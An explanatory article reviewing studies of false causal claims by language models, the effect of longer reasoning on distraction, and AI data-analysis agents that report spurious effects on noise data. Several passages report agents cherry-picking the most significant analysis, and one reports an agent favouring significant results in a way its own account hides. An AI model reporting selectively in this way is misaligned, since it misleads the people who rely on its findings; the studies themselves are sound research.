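A ← B → C

A causes B only in the first, so the claim doesn't follow, though it might still be true. A model that answers "yes" has made a causal claim that the evidence doesn't support.

Suppose instead that A and C are each correlated with B and independent of each other, but become dependent once B is known. Only A → B ← C fits, so A does cause B. Both answers assume that no hidden variable affects two of the three and that no effects cancel out exactly. Correlations can sometimes establish a cause, and a model that rejects every causal claim will be wrong in those cases.

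The claim doesn't follow in about 85% of the questions, so a model can reach about 85% accuracy by always answering "no". *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) reports that some older language models did nearly that. Besides accuracy, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar published precision (the share of accepted claims that were valid) and recall (the share of valid claims that the model accepted). Readers can use these figures to calculate how often each model accepted a claim that didn't follow, and then its sensitivity, d′, and criterion, c.

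| Model and method | Invalid claims accepted | Valid claims accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, earlier published result | 32% | 48% | 0.4 | +0.3 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, one prompt | 32% | 86% | 1.6 | −0.3 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 13% | 82% | 2.0 | +0.1 | 86% |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 5% | 63% | 2.0 | +0.7 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, four stages | 11% | 79% | 2.0 | +0.2 | 87% |
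| DeepSeek-R1, four stages | 6% | 88% | 2.7 | +0.2 | 93% |
| o3-mini, four stages | 1% | 78% | 3.0 | +0.7 | 95% |

All three reasoning models told valid claims from invalid ones much better than GPT-4. But GPT-4 is an older model, and it was tested in an earlier study with a different prompt. The reasoning models' prompt outlined a standard algorithm for solving such problems. The smallest reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, accepted as many invalid claims as GPT-4 and did better because it accepted far more valid ones.

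With one prompt, o3-mini made fewer than half as many false causal claims as the full DeepSeek-R1, but the two models were almost equally good at telling valid claims from invalid ones. o3-mini made fewer false claims because it needed more evidence to accept any claim, so it also missed more than a third of the valid ones. Its lower number of false claims therefore doesn't show that it was better at causal reasoning.

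In the last three rows, the same models did more work on each question. The researchers split the algorithm into four stages, each with its own prompt, and used a program to pass the results from one stage to the next. Token use per question, including prompts, rose from about 4,000 to 11,000 for o3-mini and from about 8,000 to 25,000 for DeepSeek-R1. All three models accepted fewer invalid claims, and their sensitivity rose. This is good evidence that additional, well-organised reasoning can reduce false causal claims. It doesn't show that length alone would do so, because the prompts also set what the models worked on and in what order.

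A Corr2Cause question suits written reasoning because the model can list every possible link and cross out those that the premises exclude. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar examined about 100 first-stage problems that an ordinary model, Llama 3.3 70B, had gotten wrong. DeepSeek-R1-70B, the same Llama model further trained on R1's output, solved them all. It returned to individual links repeatedly, most often to those that Llama got wrong. Because the sample contained only Llama's failures, it couldn't show whether reasoning introduces errors on problems that Llama got right.

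Reasoning can make a model less accurate when it has to predict what happens next. In the simulated grid world of *HalluWorld*, thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors about what was visible from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised its errors on causal questions from 20.1% to 25.2%. The researchers suspect that simulating events over many steps gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states. If so, reasoning about a story of emails and promotions could go wrong in the same way, since the story doesn't include the facts needed to check each step.

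### High scores on CLadder

CLadder, another popular benchmark, contains questions about correlations, the effects of actions, and what would have happened under other circumstances. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question starts from a causal graph with known probabilities. A program computes the correct yes-or-no answer, and a template turns the problem into ordinary language.

Some of these questions describe a correlation with no causal link behind it. For example, suppose talent and good looks are unrelated, but either can make an actor famous. Among famous actors, the two are negatively correlated, because those who lack one must usually have the other. If a question asks whether talent affects looks, the answer is "no". But this differs from the "no" in Corr2Cause. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder always supplies the causal graph and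 the numbers, so none of its questions are about whether the evidence is good enough to support a causal conclusion.

Recent reasoning models regularly score over 90% on CLadder, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, give reasons to doubt that causal reasoning explains this. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features of the questions, and it scored 87% overall and 100% on questions like the one about actors. Many of the questions have no definite answer without the background conditions and the causal graph, yet deleting these lowered five leading models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. On CounterBench, a similar benchmark with abstract variable names, leading models scored between 49% and 52%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that the models probably learned CLadder's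 patterns from copies of its questions in their training data.

The researchers also deleted single probabilities from the questions and expected accuracy to fall to 50%, but it stayed well above that. This part of their argument is weaker than they suggest, because the remaining figures can help a model guess the answer. Suppose a question asks whether a treatment raises the chance of recovery, and gives only the recovery rate with the treatment, which is 90%. "Yes" is then a sensible guess. If the recovery rates with and without the treatment are independent and equally likely to take any value, guessing this way is right 75% of the time. This can't explain why accuracy was still at least 11 points above chance after the researchers deleted all the probabilities, so their main conclusion stands.

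The yes-or-no score on the incomplete questions also gives a model no credit for noticing that it lacks the information to answer. A careful model should notice this, and it is the behaviour that matters most when testing whether models see false causes.

### False claims and excessive doubt

*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models accept flawed causal claims and, separately, how often they reject valid ones. Each claim appears in a realistic case and either rests on a valid design, such as a randomised trial, or makes a mistake, such as reversing cause and effect. On 100 cases, half of each kind, GPT-5.2 rejected every flawed claim and accepted 90% of the valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected every flawed claim but accepted only 60% of the valid ones, and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 40% of the valid ones. With only 50 flawed claims in the test,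 a model that rejected all of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 6%.

A larger test used 1,360 cases in which a correlation made a false causal claim tempting. GPT-3.5 accepted the claim in 17.3% of cases, GPT-4 Turbo in 12.5% and GPT-5.2 in 3.7%. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) found that more capable models were also less likely to mistake a correlation for an effect on CLadder. But newer models differ in many ways besides how long they reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate in the larger test, 1.5%, even though it came out before Anthropic's models had an extended thinking mode. It may have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to help check the cases, which would tend to remove those it judged differently. The test also contained no valid claims, so a model could score well by doubting every claim.

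Geng and colleagues also checked whether models' final answers reflect the flaws they notice. In 1,000 cases, five models named the flaw in a causal argument 77% to 91% of the time, but in about half of all cases, a model named the flaw and then gave a final answer that didn't reflect it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet this figure was 55%, far above its 1.5% in the other test, so the measure probably includes vague answers as well as acceptance of false claims. Even so, mentioning confounding in the chain of thought, or noting there that correlation isn't causation, doesn't guarantee a cautious answer.

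False causal claims were also the most common reasoning error in *CausalDS* (2026), which tested twelve models as agents that analyse data. In 59% of the wrong answers to its causal reasoning questions, the agent claimed that the data could determine an effect when they couldn't. In another 19%, it declined to estimate an effect that the data could determine. In many of those cases, the agent noticed a hidden common cause and gave up, although it could have worked out the effect through an intermediate variable.

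## Does longer reasoning pull models towards irrelevant information?

Gema and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning, whereas the experiments on number series and unrelated events mostly compared one model or prompt with another. They tested nine reasoning models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on tasks that mix useful information with information that only looks useful.

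Every question in these tasks has a right answer or at least one good predictor, so the experiments test whether a model gives weight to the wrong inputs rather than whether it finds patterns in pure noise. They are still the most direct evidence on whether longer reasoning draws models towards spurious features, which are inputs that look relevant but predict the outcome weakly or not at all.

### Requested and natural lengths

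In the controlled set-up, the researchers used the prompt to give the model a reasoning budget of up to 16,384 tokens and tell it, in capitals, that it must use the whole budget. OpenAI's models had "low", "medium" and "high" settings instead. The researchers also switched reasoning off in the models that allow it. With reasoning off, Opus 4 still wrote several lines of explanation in some of the published answers, so the lowest setting sometimes includes a little visible reasoning.

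In the natural set-up, the researchers prompted the model only for a step-by-step analysis, then ranked the answers to each question by length. They also ran a cautioned version of the controlled set-up, in which they gave the model a budget in the prompt but told it that it didn't have to use it all.

### Predicting grades

The grade-prediction task used data on 500 students from a public dataset. The prompt listed how many hours a day each student spent on study, sleep, social life, physical activity and extracurricular activities, as well as their stress level and gender. The model then predicted the student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt also included 0, 8 or 16 examples of other students with their grades.

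The researchers measured accuracy by root mean square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √(average of (predicted grade − true grade)²)

The RMSE is in grade points, and it gives large errors extra weight because each error is squared. Study hours have a correlation of 0.73 with true grades, so they account for about 53% of the variation in grades (0.73²). A straight-line prediction from study hours alone would have an RMSE about a third lower than predicting the average grade for everyone.

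When Opus 4 had no examples and did not reason, its predictions followed study hours fairly well. As its reasoning budget increased, they followed study hours less and sleep, stress and physical activity more, and the error (RMSE) grew. The correlation between predicted and true grades also fell. This suggests that the model misjudged the features, because marking every student too low by the same amount would raise RMSE but leave the correlation unchanged.

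One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4, was physically active for 9, and had a grade of 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, and 5 with a budget of 16,384. Its reasoning with both budgets included speculation that the student might be an athlete in intensive training, and gave exhaustion as a reason for a lower grade.

Opus 4 also noticed that the student's hours added up to exactly 24, and thought this made sense. The hours add up to 24 in all four of the student records that the researchers printed in full, so whoever compiled the dataset may have calculated one column as the time left over from the others. If that column was physical activity, the nine hours could include meals, travel and everything else the survey didn't ask about. Opus 4 had found a reason to doubt the nine-hour figure, but still built a causal explanation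 around it.

This is a single case, chosen as an illustration, and the overall results were mixed. The researchers called a trend clear if RMSE changed by more than 0.05 and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

| Error with longer reasoning, no examples | Requested budgets | Natural lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly rises | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini |
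| Clearly falls | Qwen3-32B | None |
| Flat or inconsistent | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, o3, QwQ-32B | The other seven models |

According to a chart caption in the paper, all models get worse with larger budgets when they have no examples. The chart's three models include o3, but the text and the summary table both class o3's results as inconsistent.

Gema and colleagues didn't try shuffling the grades among the example students, which would turn this task into a test of pure noise. The best prediction for every student would then be the average grade, and any spread in a model's predictions would show how much pattern it had read into the examples. With seven features and 16 examples, the strongest chance correlation would typically be around 0.4, so most prompts would contain a chance pattern that could mislead the model.

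### What examples correct

With 8 or 16 real examples, every model predicted grades more accurately. Across the requested reasoning budgets, reasoning length no longer affected accuracy for eight of the nine models, but o3-mini still got less accurate as it reasoned longer. Opus 4's predictions stayed closely tied to study hours at every budget.

The published reasoning suggests that this worked by giving the model examples to check its ideas against. Asked to predict the grade of a student who studied for 9.5 hours a day, Opus 4 looked for the most similar student among the examples and found one who studied for 9.4 hours, slept about as much and had a grade of 8.98. It predicted 8.9, and the true grade was also 8.98.

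The examples also showed the model what grades in this dataset look like. Without them, a model has to guess whether a typical student gets a 5 or an 8, so some of the fall in error may have come from learning the scale.

Examples can also mislead. The researchers built a second dataset with a Simpson's paradox, in which students who studied more had higher grades overall (a correlation of 0.63) but lower grades within each group (about −0.96). RMSE was 0.2 to 0.25 when the examples came from the same group as the student in question, 0.5 to 0.65 when they came from a mixture of groups, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from a different group.

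Reasoning for 20,000 tokens instead of 100 did not noticeably change any of these errors. The models adopted whatever relationship the examples contained. However, examples from one group provide little information about grades in another, so more reasoning was unlikely to remove the largest errors.

### Counting two things

The counting tasks are much simpler. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange" and end with a question about how many fruits you have. Between the two are one to five distractors, either statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code. The answer is always 2. The researchers wrote 2,500 questions with each kind of distractor.

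| Distractors and set-up | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, requested budgets | Falls from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Nearly perfect throughout | No clear trend |
| Probabilities, natural lengths | Similar fall | Slight fall | Falls from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Code, requested budgets | Falls from nearly 100% to about 80% | Rises, but stays below Opus 4 | No significant change |
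| Code, natural lengths | Smaller fall | Inconsistent with two or more distractors | Roughly stable |

One of Opus 4's mistakes comes close to finding a pattern in noise. The prompt described a board game and a video game, and gave a 13% probability that they were imported and a 61% probability about who had given them as presents. It also stated that there were probably no more than 38 games and that the number was probably even. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4 answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it twice considered that the answer might simply be 2, but it suspected that such precise percentages were a hint. It finally multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26.

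Opus 4 defended this answer by pointing out that 26 is even and below 38. Both conditions also hold for 36, which is 38 minus 2, and for 24, which is half the difference between 61 and 13. With several numbers to combine and such loose conditions, some calculation was bound to fit.

Only certain distractors had this effect. When the researchers inserted remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. It also didn't lower accuracy on an existing set of school mathematics problems with irrelevant details added, although the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on those. Longer reasoning seems to hurt accuracy mainly when the irrelevant material looks like something the models could use in a calculation. Gema and colleagues set out to build tasks on which longer reasoning would fail, so we can't tell from their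 results how common such failures are.

A familiar-looking question can mislead a model too. In another test, the researchers disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. One stated that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there are. When the prompt requested a reasoning budget, o3 became more accurate as distractors were added, apparently because it no longer recognised the birthday paradox and so answered the question actually asked.

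### Irrelevant documents and conversations

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to questions from 11 benchmarks. For each of 2,766 questions, they made one version with random documents, one with unrelated chat history, and one with a text that resembled the question but didn't help answer it. They tested seven models.

Most models' scores fell furthest with the look-alike texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 38% and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's by 81%. These figures exaggerate the typical loss because they are based on the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down almost to zero. With ordinary averages of the same scores, the falls are 29% and 45%.

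To study reasoning length, the researchers ranked five answers to each question by length, as Gema and colleagues had done. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, and on TauBench-Retail, where the model handles shop customers' requests. They were less accurate on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and on the reasoning puzzles of BBEH-Mini. With look-alike texts as distractors, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark in the comparison, including Musique and TauBench-Retail.

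This result fits the idea that extra reasoning helps when it is about the question and hurts when it is about the distractor. But the models set their own reasoning length, so the result could have another explanation.

### Does length cause the errors, or confusion the length?

Suppose that a model sees through the distractors on half of its attempts, and then answers briefly and correctly. On the other half it gets confused, writes at length and answers wrongly. If a researcher ranks five attempts by length, the shortest will be right unless the model was confused all five times:

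1 − 0.5^5 = 97%

The longest reasoning traces will be right only if the model was never confused, which happens 3% of the time. Accuracy appears to fall sharply as reasoning gets longer, but making this model write more or less would not affect its accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70% to 30% may be a milder case of this. It appeared only when the model chose its own length, and asking it for more reasoning had no consistent effect. Lee and colleagues also found that the more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more tokens models wrote and the more mistakes they made. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer answers. A confusing text can therefore cause both the extra length and the errors.

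Confusion can't explain Opus 4's results at requested budgets in the same way, because the researchers set those budgets. But the wording of the request might explain them. An instruction to spend thousands of tokens on counting two games could reasonably lead a model to treat the question as a trick. When the cautioned prompt told the Claude models that they need not use the whole budget, larger budgets still made them worse at counting questions with probability statements as distractors. But Opus 4 lost less accuracy with code distractors than it did without the caution, and both Claude 4 models lost less on the grades task. The demand to use every token therefore seems to cause some of the harm, but not all of it.

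In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) studied ten reasoning models on mathematics and science questions, with 16 answers to each question. Longer answers to the same question were generally less accurate, but the share of reasoning steps in abandoned attempts predicted errors more consistently than length did.

The researchers then took 240 chains of thought that had led to wrong answers to mathematics problems. They cut each one off just after an abandoned attempt and had the model continue from there eight times. In other versions, they removed the abandoned attempt or replaced it with a short summary. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

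| Model and abandoned attempt | Left in | Summarised | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first attempt | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last attempt | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first attempt | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last attempt | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

This is good evidence that a failed attempt can keep influencing a model after the model abandons it. In three of the four rows, replacing the attempt with a summary recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the harm came mainly from including the attempt in full. The summary barely helped with gpt-oss-120b's first attempts, perhaps because mentioning the idea was enough to steer the model back to it.

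The experiment probably overstates how much harm failed attempts usually do, because Feng and colleagues edited only chains that had ended in a wrong answer. In a successful chain, a failed attempt might have helped by ruling something out. The finding suggests that a model searching for rules in noise may return to rules it has rejected because they are still written in its chain.

Other work suggests that long reasoning can be a result of errors as well as a cause of them. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports the hypothesis that long answers arise when a model starts on a flawed path and struggles to recover. It also describes cases in which a model found the right answer but abandoned it after further reasoning. Stopping earlier would have helped only in those cases.

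*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mattered mainly on questions that a model solves only some of the time. On these questions, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of the model's correct answers, and lower for answers that were much shorter or longer. This result is partly built into the method, which measures each answer's length relative to the correct answers to the same question. Correct answers will cluster around their own average length, so answers far from it are more likely to be wrong.

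### Later tests

Some later experiments set the amount of reasoning directly. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested o3 on HiToM, a set of stories in which some characters deceive others. The questions are about nested beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks an object is. o3 answered 84% correctly at its lowest reasoning setting and 69% at its highest. The setting made almost no difference on a simpler benchmark of conversations.

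An output limit may have caused some of this fall. The researchers allowed 2,048 tokens per answer wherever they could adjust the limit. At four to five characters a token, that is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the length at which DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated. Many of those answers may have been unfinished. If the limit also applied to o3, higher effort would have left it fewer tokens for its answer.

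The same problem affects another result from Gong and colleagues. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy on HiToM rose from 48% to 71%. The forced stop may have helped mostly by ensuring that there was an answer. The model scored only 56% without reasoning, so a moderate amount of reasoning was useful.

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are distracted by stray remarks that resemble instructions, such as a note to use a certain format. Models had to translate, edit or otherwise process a text containing three of these remarks, and passed only if they did the task correctly and ignored all three. The researchers switched reasoning on and off but didn't vary its length.

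Reasoning made distraction worse in Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters, all used for every token. It made distraction less common in three Qwen3 models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The smallest of those three has 30 billion parameters in total, so size alone can't explain the difference. The researchers also report a benefit from reasoning in other large models, the newest of which are GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025.

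No one appears to have repeated the grade-prediction or counting tasks on models released in 2026. In HalluWorld's grid world, more reasoning slightly hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance but not GPT-5.5's. This resembles the contrast between the Claude models and o3, but the tasks are too different for it to count as a replication.

Training can reduce distraction, at least in smaller models. Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 2,000 examples to raise Qwen3-8B's pass rate from 54% to 66% when the instruction and the text came in one message. Lee and colleagues found that prompting a model to find the relevant material first rarely helped, and that fine-tuning on worked examples usually made results worse. Rewarding correct final answers worked better, but a model can earn that reward by luck or from memory while still following the distractor. They therefore also rewarded models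 for copying or paraphrasing the useful part of the prompt while reasoning. This raised average scores further for all three models they trained, and fewer chains of thought went astray.

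## Do AI agents that search data for longer report more false effects?

An AI agent that works on a dataset for longer usually writes more reasoning and runs more tests. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) contrasts repeated analysis with programming, where an agent removes mistakes by running its code and soon seeing which versions fail. Reanalysing a fixed dataset gives the agent no new evidence, and the paper argues that the agent mostly moves between hypotheses that the data appear to support.

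### Ten rounds on one experiment

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured how much such a search raises the false-positive rate. They took racing drivers, advertisements, products and users of a beer-review site from real databases and randomly assigned each to a treatment or control group. The treatment did nothing, so any significant difference between the groups was a false positive.

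The agent could choose which facts about the past to adjust for, such as how many ratings a user had written in the previous 90 days, but it couldn't change the outcome or the groups. Such adjustments are good practice because they remove noise unrelated to the treatment. After each of ten rounds, the agent saw the estimated effect, confidence interval and p-value for every adjustment it had tried. At the end, it chose one to report. According to the prompt, a product team believed in the treatment and wanted to know whether its effect was significant.

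Eleven models each analysed 240 of these experiments. Their first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, gave false positives 7.5% of the time. After ten rounds the rate was 11.1%, with individual models ranging from 9.6% to 12.5%.

The starting rate of 7.5% may differ from 5% only by chance. If all the models worked on the same 240 random assignments, as the methods in the paper's main experiments did, 7.5% is within two standard errors of 5%. The rise to 11.1% is more trustworthy because it comes from comparing two ways of analysing the same experiments.

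### Why ten analyses counted as one and a half

Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. At the first-analysis rate of 7.5%, the figure would be 54%. To find how many independent tests would give the observed 11.1%, we can solve

1 − (1 − 0.075)^m = 0.111

m = ln(0.889) / ln(0.925) ≈ 1.5

Ten rounds of search therefore did as much damage as half of one extra independent test.

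The main reason is that the ten analyses use the same units, outcomes and random assignment, and differ only in the adjustment. Across the ten datasets in the paper's main experiments, the models' first adjustments narrowed the confidence interval to about 89% of its original width. The unadjusted estimate is roughly the adjusted one plus unrelated noise from chance differences between the groups' histories, so the correlation between the two estimates is also about 0.89. Two tests this closely correlated give at least one false positive about 7% of the time, compared with nearly 10% for two independent tests.

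An agent might also fail to report the most significant analysis it found, but that seems to have made little difference here. When He and colleagues took ten adjustments that a model had proposed and always reported the most significant result, the false-positive rate was between 8.8% and 12.1%, no higher than when the models chose for themselves. In a larger check, they tested two models' proposals on 2,000 new random assignments each. Always picking the analysis most at odds with the true effect raised the error rate from about 5% to 8.0% for one model and 7.5% for the other, which again corresponds to about one and a half independent tests.

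The figure of one and a half applies to a very narrow search. An agent that can also switch outcomes or look at subgroups chooses among analyses that overlap much less.

### Locking the analysis before revealing the data

He and colleagues propose a rule called Lock Before Reveal, which lets the agent keep searching but limits which data its discoveries can affect. The experimenter divides the units into ten batches. Before anyone opens a batch, the agent proposes an adjustment, and the software fits models on earlier data to predict each unit's outcome with and without the treatment. The software then locks the adjustment and the models.

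Next, it opens the batch, calculates a score for each unit with the locked analysis, and stores the scores permanently. The agent can then study the results and improve its adjustment, but the new version applies only to later batches. After the tenth batch, the average of all stored scores is the estimated effect.

If y is a unit's outcome, and m₁ and m₀ are the predictions with and without treatment, the scores in an experiment that treats half the units are

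treated unit: (m₁ − m₀) + 2(y − m₁)

control unit: (m₁ − m₀) − 2(y − m₀)

Suppose a user would write 10 ratings with or without the treatment, but the models predict 14 with it and 12 without. The user's score is 2 + 2(10 − 14) = −6 in the treatment group and 2 − 2(10 − 12) = 6 in the control group. The user is equally likely to be in either group, so the score averages zero, which is the true effect. Bad predictions add noise but don't bias the estimate. This no longer holds if the agent can see the outcomes and assignments before choosing its models, because it can then favour predictions that happen to push the scores in one direction.

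Under this rule, the false-positive rate was 6.8%, about the same as for the first analysis. The agents still searched for ten rounds and saw p-values after each one. The false positives in the other condition therefore came from reusing the same data, not from the length of the search itself.

The usual alternative is to search one part of the data and test on the rest. He et al. compared this with Lock Before Reveal by setting aside three of the ten batches for the search. Lock Before Reveal gave confidence intervals 17% to 19% narrower because it uses all ten batches in the estimate.

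The rule requires random assignment with known probabilities, and its guarantee holds only if the stopping point is fixed in advance. An agent that checked the result after every batch and stopped at the first significant one would again produce extra false positives.

### When the agent chooses the question

Agents report far more false effects when they can decide what to test. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort did so 88% of the time. The highest rate among the four was 98%.

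Reporting the best of 15 independent tests at the 5% level would produce a false effect 54% of the time, and reporting the best of 41 would do so 88% of the time. The agents could have run fewer tests than that, since looking at a chart once can rule out dozens of unpromising ones. The request also matters because it implies that there is something to find, much as "explain the regularity" did in Ishikawa and colleagues' experiment with number series.

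The agents often tried to correct their p-values for the number of tests they had run. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this didn't bring the error rate down to the stated level, because the agents had looked at the data before choosing which tests to run and correct for.

Their own correction relies on the fact that, unlike a human researcher, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. The procedure draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's final analysis on each. It sorts the subsamples into those with a p-value at least as small as the original and those with a larger one. It then gives some subsamples of each kind to a fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, and counts how often the copy chooses the same analysis. The corrected p-value is

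p × (share choosing it when the result looks this good) / (share choosing it overall)

Suppose an agent studying the minimum wage reports an effect on teenagers with p = 0.03. In the replays, it chooses to study teenagers 80% of the time when their result looks this good and 40% of the time otherwise. Overall, it chooses them 0.03 × 80% + 0.97 × 40%, or about 41%, of the time. The corrected p-value is 0.03 × 80/41, or 0.058, which is no longer significant. If the agent always studied teenagers, both rates would be 100% and the p-value wouldn't change.

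In simulations, this method brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. It requires many reruns and assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and behaves similarly on smaller samples.

The replays also reveal when an agent favors significant results, which its own account can hide. On survey data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant, even though it explicitly tried to restrain its search. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same analysis of a well-known minimum-wage dataset, even though the prompt asked for the most statistically compelling result.

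### Forecasting returns from noise

*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) tested agents on both noise and real patterns. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. It had to build a forecasting model and say whether the model would predict returns better than the average of all past returns. It could also conclude that nothing predicted the returns. Each agent could make up to 40 calls in total to run code and record the models it evaluated.

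In 110 of the series, none of the predictors had any connection to the returns. In 16% of these, GPT-6.1 Sol predicted that its model would beat the average. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 34%, the open model Qwen3-32B in 35% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%. A conventional regression test, corrected for testing nine variables, found a false predictor in 8%.

An analyst who tests eight independent predictors at the 5% level, without any correction, will find at least one significant about 34% of the time. In a subset of 80 of the null series, this rate was 51%, because these series happened to contain unusually many misleading predictors. The agents' rates on the same 80 series were lower, between 16% and 42%, but all except Sol's were closer to the uncorrected analyst's rate than to the corrected test's.

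The agents were also overconfident. When Opus predicted that its model would beat the average, it gave a mean probability of 59%, but the model did so in only 41% of those cases over the next 360 months. For Terra, the figures were 66% and 35%.

Liu didn't vary the amount of search. The three commercial agents ran at their developers' high-reasoning settings, which aren't equivalent, so the differences between agents can't show whether more reasoning raises or lowers the false-positive rate.

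### One sentence about significance

Liu then added a sentence to the prompt instructing the three commercial agents to predict success only if they would reject "no predictability" at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had evaluated. On the null series, 100 verdicts changed from positive to negative and none the other way. But the agents also missed more of the real predictors in a second set of 80 series, where one variable accounted for 1% of the variation in returns.

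The table includes d′ (sensitivity) and c (criterion), calculated from the counts with the usual correction for small numbers. Sol and Terra's figures without the rule come from new runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Agent and prompt | False positives (110 series) | Detections (80 series) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, no rule | 34% | 74% | 1.05 | −0.10 |
| Opus 5.5, 5% rule | 3% | 45% | 1.73 | +0.99 |
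| Sol, no rule | 20% | 59% | 1.05 | +0.31 |
| Sol, 5% rule | 0% | 6% | 1.12 | +2.05 |
| Terra, no rule | 41% | 71% | 0.78 | −0.16 |
| Terra, 5% rule | 1% | 15% | 1.19 | +1.61 |
| Qwen3-32B, no rule | 35% | 44% | 0.21 | +0.26 |
| Regression test | 8% | 56% | 1.52 | +0.61 |

The sentence clearly made the agents demand more evidence. It is unclear whether it also made them better at telling signal from noise, because under the rule Opus had only three false positives, Terra one and Sol none. A single false positive would have lowered Sol's d′ from 1.12 to 0.72.

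The rise for Opus is about twice its standard error. But a stricter criterion alone could produce the same rise if the evidence varies more for real patterns than for noise. This would require a slope of about 0.5, which is at the low end of the range that *LLMs as Signal Detectors* found for models judging answers.

Sol and Terra became stricter than the instruction required. According to Liu, a regression test strict enough to give 1% false positives would still detect about 25% of the real predictors, while Sol detected 6% and Terra 15%. Opus detected 45%, slightly more than the 39% that the comparable test would detect.

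The agents also responded to wording unrelated to standards of evidence. In a separate experiment with 160 series, some null and some not, Liu added a sentence about earlier research. Opus gave a positive verdict 32% of the time when told that forecasting was very unlikely to work, 46% without the added sentence, and 61% when told that there was a genuine signal. Sol's and Terra's verdicts shifted even more. Liu drew the random shocks in this experiment from a limited pool of real ones, and some of Terra's models exploited the repetitions, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

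### Shuffled datasets

The data in these experiments were simulated or had a randomly assigned treatment. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) instead turned 11 published datasets into pure noise by shuffling every column independently. The agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, answered a research question about each dataset, such as whether having children makes people less likely to have affairs. It answered on a scale from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes"). The agent analysed each dataset 100 times in shuffled form and 100 times in its original form.

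On shuffled data, the average answer was 24, and no dataset averaged above 32. The agent usually, but not always, recognised noise. Rewolinski and colleagues read its explanations for the strong "yes" answers and traced most of them to two causes.

Sometimes the agent misread its own statistics. On the shuffled affairs data, it found that 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair. The p-values were 0.78 in a simple comparison and 0.87 in a regression, but the agent still concluded that the data were evidence for an effect and answered 80. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which trains agents to test hypotheses, also found that current agents can make subtle errors even when the test is well defined.

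In other cases, the agent ran several tests and relied on the most favourable. One question asked whether children's tendency to copy others varies with age and culture. Neither age nor culture affected whether the children copied anyone, and age didn't affect whether they followed the majority. But some of the differences between sites in following the majority were significant (the smallest p-value was 0.006), and the agent answered 70. With eight sites and two outcomes, the agent had about 16 coefficients. If they were independent, at least one would have a p-value that small by chance about 9% of the time.

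An agent that reasons for longer could correct the first error by rereading its output and noticing that 0.78 isn't significant, but running more tests would make the second error more common. Rewolinski and colleagues don't say how often each error occurred, and they used only the high reasoning setting, so their results can't show which effect is larger.

To test whether a review would help, a second agent read each finished analysis and estimated how often a repeat would give a more positive answer. On shuffled data, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with what the repeats gave. The reviewer couldn't run any analyses, so this is weak evidence about reviews that include fresh tests.

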